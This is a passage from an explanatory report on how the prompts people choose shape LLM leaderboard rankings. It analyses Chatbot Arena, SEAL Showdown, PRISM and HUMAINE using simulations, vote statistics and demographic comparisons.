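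The researchers then varied how strongly the two qualities went together. If the more truthful answer is also the one that follows instructions better, it wins whatever the weights are, so the comparison is no help in finding them. Only pairs in which the qualities point in opposite directions are informative. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with correlation *r*, the share of such pairs is

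$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 50% when the qualities are unrelated, about 30% at a correlation of 0.6 and 14% at 0.9.

Each training set had 15,000 comparisons. As the correlation in the training data rose from zero to 0.9, accuracy fell only slightly on test pairs with the same correlation, from 69.3% to 67.6%, but it fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs in which the two qualities conflicted. At a correlation of 0.6, which is realistic because the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, accuracy was 67.8% on pairs with the same correlation and 59.7% on conflicting pairs.

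The gap was already 4.8 points at zero correlation, probably because pairs with conflicting qualities are harder in general, as the qualities partly cancel and leave the answers close in value. Correlation added only the other 3.3 of the 8.1 points at 0.6. More data could shrink this error, since a larger dataset would contain more of the informative pairs. In the HH-RLHF experiment at ρ = 1.0, however, a larger dataset would still contain no mismatched comparisons.

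### A model that leaves before the prompts change

Singh and colleagues studied what happens to a leaderboard when models leave it. Researchers at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, led the team. Of the 243 public models they counted on the site, 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests by spring 2025. After a model leaves, its old votes still affect the scores of the models it was compared with, even if visitors now write other kinds of prompts.

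Their simulation has four models and two kinds of task. They chose these chances of winning:

| Contest | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A 40%, B 50%, tie 10% | A 50%, B 30%, tie 20% |
| A against C | A 40%, C 60% | A 50%, C 30%, tie 20% |
| A against D | A 60%, D 40% | A 80%, D 20% |
| B against C | B 70%, C 30% | B 60%, C 40% |
| B against D | B 90%, D 10% | B 20%, D 80% |
| C against D | C 70%, D 30% | C 10%, D 90% |

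Model D is poor at Task 1 and good at Task 2. The simulation runs 1,000 battles mostly on Task 1, then 1,000 more in which the mix shifts towards Task 2. In one scenario all four models take part throughout, and in the other D leaves after the first 1,000 battles. Singh and colleagues computed the scores with Arena's published code. When D left, A and D ranked lower than in the first scenario, and B and C ranked higher.

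The reason is easier to follow in a simplified version. Suppose the first half is all Task 1 and the second half all Task 2, every available pair meets equally often, and a tie counts as half a win. If all four models stay, each pair meets equally often on both tasks. B's win rate against D is 90% on Task 1 and 20% on Task 2, which averages 55%. A's win rate against D is 60% on Task 1 and 80% on Task 2, which averages 70%.

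If D leaves halfway, these records cover only Task 1. B keeps its 90% record against D and avoids Task 2, where it would usually lose to D. C likewise keeps a 70% record that would have fallen to 40%. A misses the contests that would have raised its record against D from 60% to 70%. D leaves with a 27% win rate, although it would have won 63% of its contests on Task 2.

| Model | Share of wins if all stay | Rank | Share of wins if D leaves | Rank |
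|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 1 | 55.0% | 2 |
| B | 55.8% | 2 | 59.3% | 1 |
| C | 41.7% | 4 | 45.7% | 3 |
| D | 45.0% | 3 | 26.7% | 4 |

The ranks come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these results, and every model moves in the direction that Singh and colleagues reported. After D leaves, the scores imply that B would beat A 53% of the time, even though A took 55% of the points in their direct contests in the same data.

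The shift in prompts causes only part of this. If every pair had met on an even mix of the two tasks throughout, D's departure would still have put B above A, because much of A's lead comes from an unusually good record against D, and contests with C count for more once D has gone. But D would have stayed third, about 50 points behind A on Arena's scale, instead of ending about 185 points behind. Both published scenarios include the shift, so they do not separate its effect from that of the departure. Chance could also reverse the order of A and B. With 1,000 battles per model, it typically moves a model's share of wins by one or two percentage points, and only 1.7 points separate A and B when all four models stay.

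Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with all four models present as the true one. That ranking is right for someone who splits their work evenly between the two tasks. By the end of the simulation, though, most prompts are for Task 2, and on that task alone the order is A, D, B, C. A visitor who wanted help with Task 2 would find the second-best model ranked third if D had stayed and last if D had left.

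When models leave the pool, the ranking can also become wrong even if prompts have no effect. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave seven models fixed strengths between 1,000 and 1,450 points and ran 2,000 battles. When any two models could meet, the Bradley–Terry scores recovered the true order. When only some pairs could meet, the scores put the four weakest models in the wrong order, because too few battles linked them to the rest.

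More votes would not correct the ranking in the simplified example, since its win rates are already exact. *AnyRank* (2026) describes another case in which the Bradley–Terry model assigns higher confidence to a wrong order as data accumulate. One program completes 80% or 90% of its subgoals every time. Another completes all of them in 70% of its attempts and none in the rest. The steady program has the better average, at 85% against 70%, but the erratic one wins 70% of their contests and so ranks higher. This error comes from how contests are scored, not from the prompts.

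### How realistic the chosen numbers are

The leaderboard simulation shows that a model's departure and a change of prompts can together reorder a ranking, but how far the ranking moves depends on numbers that the researchers made up. In its official reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena raises this objection to a different simulation in the paper, about developers who test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best one. LMArena points out that the size of that effect depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had set arbitrarily. LMArena promises to mark retired models clearly but doesn't discuss the simulation with the departing model. The objection applies to that simulation too, because C beats D 70% of the time on one task and 10% on the other, and few pairs of real models are likely to differ that much between tasks.

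There is better evidence that models' relative strengths do vary by task. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings on Arena differ substantially between categories of prompt, with sharp differences in data processing and mathematics. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) used real Arena votes to compute a Bradley–Terry ranking for each category, then simulated voters whose preferences scatter around those rankings. The simulation was designed to compare ranking methods, so it does not estimate the bias from letting raters choose their prompts. But the same approach could replace the invented win rates in the four-model simulation with measured ones.

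Real votes also depart from the Bradley–Terry model for reasons unrelated to the prompt mix. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' scores predict. The researchers attribute this to raters deciding on the few details that differ when two answers are nearly alike. The effect persisted after they checked for differences in prompts, topics and timing. Scores that mispredict real votes are therefore, by themselves, weak evidence that the models were compared on different prompts.

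## Public leaderboards built on users' own prompts

The effect of a changing prompt mix on a real ranking depends on how fast the prompts change and how much each model's standing varies between kinds of prompt. Arena has released enough votes for researchers to measure both.

### Which models meet and which votes count

In its first year, Arena favoured contests between models of similar strength because they need more votes to tell apart. Public models now have roughly equal chances of appearing. Every contest must include at least one public model, and at least a fifth must include only public models. The rest can include unreleased models under code names. The 30 April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), listed exceptions to equal chances that included extra appearances for new and leading models. By October, the policy mentioned only adjustments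 for the integrity of the leaderboard and the user experience. Extra appearances for a new model concentrate its votes in the weeks after its launch, so its results depend more on what people were asking then.

A model enters the ranking after at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. Visitors can vote as often as they like. After each vote the site draws two new models, even if the visitor continues the same conversation, so someone debugging code can cast several votes on closely related prompts. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, though a few people may have voted far more often. Chiang and colleagues tested a method for spotting abnormal voters on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless (such as typing "hi" a hundred times) and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the method caught 13 of the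 abnormal users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

Arena's filters also removed conversations that named a model or its developer, since those votes were no longer blind. Singh and colleagues note that Arena removes duplicate prompts from the data it releases, but its evaluation policy has no rule about duplicates in the votes behind the ranking, so it is unclear whether those are removed too.

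Arena now makes comparisons out of ordinary chats, which introduced two new distortions. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each distortion to the Bradley–Terry calculation to estimate its effect and remove it from the scores. Neither term adjusts for the longer and harder prompts in these chats. Arena also discards comparisons that users skip, which could distort the scores in the same way as visitors leaving without voting.

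### The case for letting visitors ask anything

The operators mainly argue that developers cannot prepare their models for questions that nobody has asked yet. In support, LMArena (Arena's name until January 2026) said that around 70% of each month's prompts were new. It also argued that people vote more carefully on questions they care about, and that the site attracts specialists whom no labelling firm could hire. Someone who wrote a prompt also knows what they wanted from it, while a rater given someone else's prompt has to guess.

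Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 600 clusters by topic, and the largest, on wordplay and phonetics, held only 1% of them. Graduate students then rejudged a sample of contests, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts online. The students agreed with the visitors 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time, so visitors' votes were only a little less reliable than the students'.

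Users can know what they want without knowing the right answer. *Who Defines "Best"?* examined 2,143 maths problems that visitors had asked in mid-2025, using two AI models to check the answers. In 23% of them, one answer was right and the other wrong, and visitors named the right one the winner in only 74% of those cases.

The argument that users keep supplying fresh prompts holds better for individual questions than for kinds of question. Singh and colleagues studied 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the monthly sets by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. But most of the repetition was within a month, and only 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A developer who trained on December's prompts would therefore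 rarely have seen the same ones in January, but would have seen many similar ones.

Some of the repeated prompts do little to help compare models. In the votes from mid-2025, visitors asked 205 times, in slightly different words, how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". More than 1,000 prompts were plain greetings, and visitors picked a winner in 79% of those contests even though the answers were often nearly the same. Together these prompts make up less than 1% of the 135,634 votes, so they can add some noise to comparisons between closely ranked models but can hardly reorder the whole table.

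### What visitors ask, and how that has changed

The clearest change is in language. A chart by Singh and colleagues shows English falling from over 80% of Arena's prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, a drop of about 30 percentage points. Their text gives a smaller change, with other languages rising from 23.9% to 43.5%, which would mean English fell about 20 points, from 76% to 57%. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later and 15.7% in December 2024.

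Arena's decisions may have caused some of the change. Chinese accounted for 5% to 7% of prompts in 2023 and rose to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a separate Chinese ranking. By January 2025 it had fallen to 6.2%. A model that collected most of its votes in March 2024 received well over twice the share of Chinese prompts as one that joined the following winter. The simulation with the departing model imitates this situation using two invented tasks instead of languages.

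Maths, coding and longer conversations also became more common over the same period. By mid-2025 about 30% of the prompts were about programming and software, according to *Who Defines "Best"?*, which sorted the most recent votes Arena had released at the time. Arena has said how the mix is changing in 2026, but not by how much. The chats that Arena began counting in May have harder prompts and have increased the number of votes per day, so the mix may now be changing faster.

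A reset can also cause models' votes to cover different periods. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, including code and search, using only votes cast on or after 1 July. It kept the older votes for rival models. A two-week difference in dates probably matters little, but the votes for models that have been on the site for a year cover a quite different period.

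Little is known about who visits Arena. The site describes its visitors as a mixture of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without giving proportions. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues expected hobbyists and researchers to dominate, and warned that this could skew the prompts. Singh and colleagues think the site leans towards developers. They cite a count showing that an early release of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many of the long documents people work with in offices.

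Without data on the visitors, it is hard to tell whether a change in prompts comes from new people or from the same people asking new things. The growth in Russian prompts almost certainly came from new people. If so, the raters changed along with the prompts, and a model that gained from the change may write better Russian than other models or may suit the new raters' tastes.

### How far rankings move with the prompt

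One model's lead over another can vary widely between topics without changing which is ahead. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the contests on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. A different mix of topics can reverse the order of two models only if each leads on at least one topic. GPT-4 led on every topic they reported, so no mix of those topics would have put Llama 2 ahead.

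A separate ranking for each topic could reveal such reversals, but most topics have too few votes. Database queries in the language SQL make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so ranking models on SQL alone would require close to a million votes across all topics. For *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that takes a prompt and produces a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models. This gives every prompt its own ranking, and the system can rank models on a new prompt by using what it learned from similar ones. Several members of the team also worked on the original *Chatbot Arena* paper.

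The system was trained on up to 1.5 million Arena votes and tested on 41,507 others. It predicted the test votes much better than the ordinary ranking did, and this improvement was several times as large as the ordinary ranking's improvement over guessing. The system predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would have a clear advantage over GPT-4o in arithmetic and a clear disadvantage in writing a suspenseful horror story.

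Frick and colleagues then turned the system into a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. They entered four versions of the router on Arena in January 2025, and all four outscored the best single model available to them, Gemini-exp-1206. The best version scored 1,389 points, compared with 1,364 for Gemini-exp-1206. That gap corresponds to winning 54% of votes, but it may be slightly overstated, because the researchers could not explain why this version did better than their larger ones. For the average Arena visitor, picking the right model for each prompt was only a modest improvement on always using the top-ranked one. When entrants were compared by their scores in their worst categories, the best router led the best single model by a larger margin of 51 points.

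The router's gains could reflect the tastes of the people who write each kind of prompt as well as the models' abilities, but Frick and colleagues have some evidence that ability matters. On LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers, the router scored higher than any single model it could choose from, a result that preferences about style could not have produced.

### Which rank changes are larger than chance

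A ranking for a narrow kind of prompt rests on fewer votes, so some of its surprises will be due to chance. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, calculated how far each rank could be off. They used Arena's votes from April to July 2025 on ten well-known models. Arena labels each prompt with any of ten tags, such as "code" or "creativity", and the researchers gave model *i* the score

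$$\theta_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + x^{\top}\beta_i$$

where *x* records which tags the prompt has. Each model starts from its own baseline, β₀ᵢ, and every tag raises or lowers its score by a fixed amount. The researchers then worked out which differences between pairs of models were too large to be due to chance. If a model clearly loses to two others and clearly beats three, its rank among the ten must lie between third and seventh.

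The table gives estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Model | Code | Maths | Problem solving | Creativity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 2 (1–8) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 9 (6–10) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 4 (1–7) | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) |
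| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 8 (1–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) |

Grok-4 ranks first on prompts with the "specificity" tag and between sixth and tenth on problem solving. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. The same goes for Qwen-Max, which is in the top four on code and in the bottom five on specificity. In maths, the four leading models in the table all have the same interval, from first to seventh, so their order means little. The full results contain a hundred such intervals, and up to five could miss the true rank by chance.

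Some models' ranks change little with the type of prompt. ChatGPT-4o was among the top four for all ten tags and DeepSeek-R1 among the top five, while Amazon Nova Pro never rose above seventh. A buyer choosing between ChatGPT-4o and Nova could rely on the overall ranking almost whatever they plan to ask, but a choice between Grok-4 and Qwen-Max depends on the task. For prompts that combined six tags typical of complex coding, Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked Qwen-Max second and Grok-4 last. For a combination of four tags typical of creative work, Grok-4 was first and Qwen-Max ninth. These results rely on the assumption that the effects of tags add up. Grok-4's last place is a reason for caution, because it ranked fifth on prompts with the code tag alone and first on those with the domain knowledge tag, which is also part of the coding combination.

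The researchers also used about 55,000 older votes to rank five models at different prompt lengths. GPT-4-1106 was reliably first on prompts shorter than 240 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five could have ranked anywhere from first to last, probably because few visitors write such long prompts. A law firm that wants a model to read contracts would therefore learn little from these votes.

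*Who Defines "Best"?* analysed the same release with more models and narrower topics. The researchers sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared the ranking of models in each category with the overall ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, but 0.76 for simple queries, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for data processing.

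None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The researchers asked an AI model to explain the votes, and it attributed Claude's wins to precision in handling structured data. Minimax-m1 rose from 19th overall to first in maths, with 138 wins and 30 losses, a record far too lopsided to be due to chance. Kimi K2 fell 16 places on political and historical disputes, but that drop is based on few votes.

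The two 2026 studies both found that some models do better on technical work and others on everyday conversation. The studies share most of their data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both also describe only the people who chose to ask each kind of question.

### Training a model for Arena's prompts

If the ranking depends on the prompts, a developer can gain by training on prompts like those Arena's visitors write. To test how large the gain might be, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of the same small language model, with Arena data as 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, multilingual tasks, maths and code. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. As a check, they also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice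 test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the general knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues consider this gain a conservative estimate, because they trained each version only once and did not search for the best settings. They also calculate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, so any such advantage would mostly go to large companies.

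LMArena replied that the experiment had not measured performance on Arena. It used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, and GPT-4o judged the answers instead of people. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's own. But a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on similar data, for example if training teaches it a style that GPT-4o rates highly. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena's kind of prompt, but the 112% figure does not measure a gain on the leaderboard.

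The experiment also has no comparison with real conversations from another source, so it is hard to tell whether the model improved because it had learned Arena's particular mix or because real chats are better training material than Cohere's mixture.

LMArena also disputed the paper's figures on access to data, saying that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues estimated 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose training data or code may not be. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

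One developer, Meta, is known to have tuned a model for votes. In April 2025 it entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that differed from the version it released to the public. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version and tightened its rules. Under the current policy, a developer whose model enters the ranking before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, but the developer can still tune that version for votes.

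Developers can also still get data for such tuning. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed them to receive up to 20% of the votes from the test of an unreleased model. In its current policy, LMArena promises them conversation data to help them improve their models but doesn't specify how much.

Training a model to answer Arena's prompts well makes it more useful if those prompts resemble what people ask elsewhere. But the ranking misleads buyers whose prompts are different, because the trained model's lead on Arena overstates its lead on their own work.

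### SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard with data on its users

The data company Scale AI launched a competing leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) contains figures on the users and their prompts. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the app occasionally offers a comparison between that model and a randomly chosen opponent, with both names hidden. Users can decline before seeing either answer, which reduces the bias from people dropping out because of what they read, though they can still leave after the answers appear.

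Arena draws both models at random, but on Showdown the user has already picked one of them and can match it to the task, as compar:IA users can when they choose the models themselves. Different models can therefore get different kinds of prompts. Scale AI adds a term to its Bradley–Terry model for whichever model was already in the conversation, which can remove that model's average advantage but not the differences in prompts.

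Each user may have only one account. About a third of the users are in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. According to their résumés, 89% have a degree or are studying for one. English accounts for 65% of prompts. These users are not typical of the general population, but an analyst can at least see how they differ from it.

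Scale AI considers its users casual rather than enthusiasts because about 60% of them had taken part in three comparisons or fewer. This is weak evidence, since Arena's users also averaged fewer than three votes each by January 2024, and Arena's operators expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Their prompts are better evidence, because coding makes up 12.4% of Scale AI users' prompts and reasoning 4.0%, while programming and software make up about 30% on Arena. The two studies used different categories, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

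This lighter mix affects the ranking. Scale AI compared versions of Claude that reason at length before answering with versions that don't. The reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to raise their ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,094 points without extended reasoning and 1,067 with it. Part of the gap comes from an adjustment for loading time, which lowers the scores of slow models because Showdown's users tended to prefer answers that took longer. Before any such adjustments, the two versions tied for second place. A company whose questions are mostly difficult could reasonably choose the version that Showdown ranks lower.

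Scale AI is also stricter about access to data. It does not give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, and it holds back similar data for 60 days after collection. These rules make it harder for developers to train for the current prompt mix, but they also prevent outside researchers from splitting Showdown's votes by topic, as they did with Arena's, to see which models would change places.

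## Panels that record who the raters are

Arena's public log leaves out voters' ages, so nobody can use it to tell whether older and younger people like different answers. Researchers who pay a panel can ask its members their ages. PRISM, HUMAINE and PRISM-X, a follow-up to PRISM, link each person's background to the prompts they wrote and the ratings they gave. But participants in all three wrote their own prompts, so a difference in ratings between two groups may come from their tastes or from their prompts. The size of this problem depends partly on how much the groups' prompts differ.

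### What men and women, young and old, ask

In 2025, OpenAI and a Harvard economist published the largest study of this question, using messages to ChatGPT. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, they drew 1.58 million messages at random from adults' conversations with the consumer version between May 2024 and July 2025. They inferred gender from first names and relied on self-reported ages. The Independent reported that users with typically feminine names more often wanted practical guidance and help with writing, while users with typically masculine names more often wanted technical help and multimedia.

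Prompts also vary with age. Gizmodo reported that the share of messages about work increases as users get older. The oldest users are an exception, as United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives a share of only 16% for those aged 66 and over, presumably because many of them have retired. HUMAINE puts everyone aged 55 and over in one group, which combines people who ask about their jobs with retired people.

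ChatGPT's users have also changed. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that among users whose names suggested a gender, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. If the same shift happened on a comparison site, requests for writing help would probably become more common there even if nobody changed their habits.

First names are an imperfect guide to gender, and the researchers counted topics but did not compare which models each group preferred. Their results are good evidence that the mix of prompts differs between groups, but they do not show whether the differences are large enough to change a ranking.

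### Who raises which topic in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM's data between 22 November and 22 December 2023. They surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them then had a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. All of these models are now obsolete, so PRISM's rankings are out of date, but its record of who asked what is still useful. The panel includes at least 300 people each from Britain and the United States, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and smaller samples from the rest of the world. The researchers asked each person for six conversations, two on any subject, two on the person's values, and two on a subject that divides their community.

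To see whether different people start different conversations, they used software to sort the opening prompts by meaning. About 70% of the prompts fell into 22 topics, from job hunting to the weather, and the rest did not fit any. For each topic *t*, they then estimated a regression of the form

$$P(\text{topic } t) = \alpha_t + \text{gender} + \text{age} + \text{birth region} + \text{ethnicity} + \text{religion} + \text{theme}$$

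Each term adds or subtracts a fixed amount of probability compared with a reference group. For example, the coefficient for women is how much more likely women are to open with that topic than men with the same other traits and theme.

Of the 638 demographic coefficients, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level. Chance alone would produce about six, so the groups did raise different topics. Women and non-binary people asked more than men about gender and LGBTQ+ issues. People aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel, and less about relationships and job hunting, than those aged 18 to 24. Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants. People from almost every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did.

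Some of these associations are hard to attribute to a single trait. Participants from the Middle East were more likely to bring up the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94% of them came from Israel and 57% were Jewish, so the regression can hardly separate the effects of region and religion.

The theme predicted the topic better than demographics did. The paper's totals imply that 37 of the 44 theme coefficients were significant. This is partly because each theme covers about a third of the data, while some demographic groups are small, which makes their effects harder to detect. Even so, a single sentence of instructions considerably changed what people asked.

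On average, the regressions explained only 3% of the variation in whether a prompt belonged to a topic. This measure is low for any rare topic, even if some groups raise it much more often than others. Suppose 2% of one group's prompts are about travel, compared with 6% in another group of the same size. Group membership would explain only 1% of the variation, although the second group asks about travel three times as often. The 3% figure means that demographics are a poor guide to what an individual will ask, but groups can still differ in their mix of prompts.

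Kirk and colleagues analysed only opening prompts and warn that this may make the conversations look more alike than they were. Two people with opposite views on abortion may both start by asking what the model thinks of it. A topic can also combine different local concerns. The elections topic, for example, includes questions about Donald Trump and about Australia's referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament.

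### How often different people ask the same thing

Comparing groups on the same prompts requires overlap. Kirk and colleagues looked for it by clustering prompts that meant nearly the same thing. They measured how mixed the authors of each cluster were with Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

where *p* with the subscript *g* is the share of the authors who belong to group *g*. Entropy is 0 if all the authors belong to one group and 1 if they are split equally between two. The researchers compared each cluster's entropy with that of random draws of the same number of people from the panel, and added up the results for gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region. In 84% of clusters, the authors were at least as mixed as chance would make them.

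This is encouraging, but it covers a small part of the data. The 273 clusters averaged 3.8 prompts each, so only about 1,030 prompts, or 13% of the total, had a close match from another participant. The test is also weak for clusters this small, because a few people drawn at random will often look lopsided too. Many of the matches are of little use for studying values. Under the strictest definition of a match, the three largest clusters were "Hello", "Hello, how are you" and "Hi".

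Some of the less mixed clusters were about national politics. White Americans wrote most of the prompts about gun laws, and White Britons wrote those about Brexit and Scottish independence. A comparison between countries would have almost no shared prompts on such subjects.

In PRISM, every broad topic attracted people from varied backgrounds, but groups overlapped little on specific questions. An analyst who wants enough data therefore has to compare groups by topic, and people may still ask different things within a topic.

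### Ratings of identical answers

Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which at least two participants happened to rate an identical answer to an identical prompt. The highest and lowest ratings differed by an average of 35 points out of 100. In one case, three people asked "Does God exist?" and the model Flan-T5-XXL replied "yes" to each of them. One person rated the answer 71 and the other two rated it 17.

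To find out how much of this came from careless use of the slider, they looked at 44 cases in which two or more models gave the same person the same answer. Those ratings differed by only 5.8 points on average, and half of them by one point or less. One person's ratings of the same answer therefore varied much less than ratings from different people.

However, some of the disagreement probably comes from how people use the scale. Eight people got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and rated it anywhere from 21 to 100. They are unlikely to have felt so differently about a greeting. Some people give high ratings to most things and others don't, and comparing a person's ratings within one conversation does not reveal this.

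An analyst could correct for differences in how harshly people rate by measuring each rating against the person's own average. Kirk and colleagues explain that this could also remove real dissatisfaction, since a participant who gives low ratings throughout may be a harsh judge or may belong to a community that all the models serve badly. Analysts can't tell which from the PRISM data. The adjustment did not change PRISM's ranking of the models, but it matters more when comparing how satisfied different groups are.

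These cases also compare individuals, and most involve only two people. They show that tastes differ even when the prompt and answer are the same, but not that the differences are linked to religion, age or gender. The "Does God exist?" cluster described earlier doesn't show that either, because its fourteen members selected themselves by asking the question.

Kirk and colleagues compared men's and women's average ratings of each model within each topic. They cite the differences that remained within topics as some reassurance that topics do not explain everything. The evidence is thin because the ratings are split among 462 comparisons, one for each combination of 22 topics and 21 models. The topic of war, for example, has 84 prompts with up to four answers each, or about 16 ratings per model from men and women combined. The researchers also advise caution about these results.

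### Rankings by theme and region

PRISM's model rankings changed with the theme of the conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when raters could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the reverse. A panel that talked more about controversial subjects would have ranked Zephyr higher, even if it liked Zephyr's answers on each theme no more than PRISM's raters did.

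One possible reason is that some models refused to discuss sensitive subjects. In a regression on features of the text, refusals were rated about 9 points lower than other answers. But the regression did not hold the topic or the model constant, so prompts that provoke refusals may get lower ratings whether or not a model refuses. In conversations with at least one refusal, participants chose a model that had not refused 73% of the time. If one of four models refuses, choosing at random would give 75%, so this figure alone is not evidence that people avoid refusals.

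Rankings also differed by region. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. To keep the themes from causing such differences, Kirk and colleagues used a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations, in which each of 1,246 participants had the same number of conversations on every theme. Without this step, models like Zephyr would have ranked higher in regions whose participants preferred to discuss controversies.

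Balancing the themes still leaves the prompts unbalanced. For the third theme, raters were told to bring up something controversial in "your community, culture or country", so people in different countries were likely to ask about different things. A Mexican and an Israeli could both follow the instructions without asking about any of the same subjects.

Many of the regional shifts could also be due to chance. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, almost any of the top ten models could come first. Britain and the United States account for at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, which leaves at most 900 for all the other regions. The shifts of four and seven places are also among the largest across many combinations of model and region, and the largest differences in a long list tend to be partly luck.

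PRISM's ranking also differed from Arena's. Among the 14 models tested in both, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and Zephyr did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be because Arena's prompts were more about tasks and coding, PRISM's participants were more diverse, or paid participants had different incentives. PRISM also instructed its models to keep answers under 50 words, which Arena did not. Because the two differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot show that the panel's diversity changed the ranking.

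The researchers acknowledge that topics and the models' abilities confound the differences between groups, and that it is hard to tell why people's preferences differ when topics, models and answers all vary. They let people choose their own prompts because this was closer to normal use and because they wanted to study what people would talk about.

Kirk and colleagues also ran an experiment on who gets to choose a model. They drew groups of 100 people from the American sample, picked the model each group rated highest, and measured how well it suited everyone else. When the group was all men, the chosen model tended to be worse for the rest of the population. This could be because men like different answers, or because they had different conversations and so picked models that were good at those. Here too, Kirk and colleagues say the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A developer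 would need ratings from women if men like different answers, but if only the conversations differed, ratings from men on the prompts women write might be enough.

### The age gap in HUMAINE

HUMAINE is larger and more recent. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, on any subject they liked. In each conversation, two models received the same messages at the same time. Half of the conversations had six turns or more.

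Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The researchers measured disagreement as the average difference between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank.

| Groups compared by | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium fell from second place among the youngest British raters to tenth among the oldest, and from first to fifth among Americans. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older raters, who ranked it first in both countries. Petrova and colleagues conclude that age is the main source of disagreement about models. Prolific later reported the same pattern with nearly 27,000 raters and 29 models.

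The statistical model behind these results is an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties. For a contest between models *i* and *j*, it calculates an advantage

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j)$$

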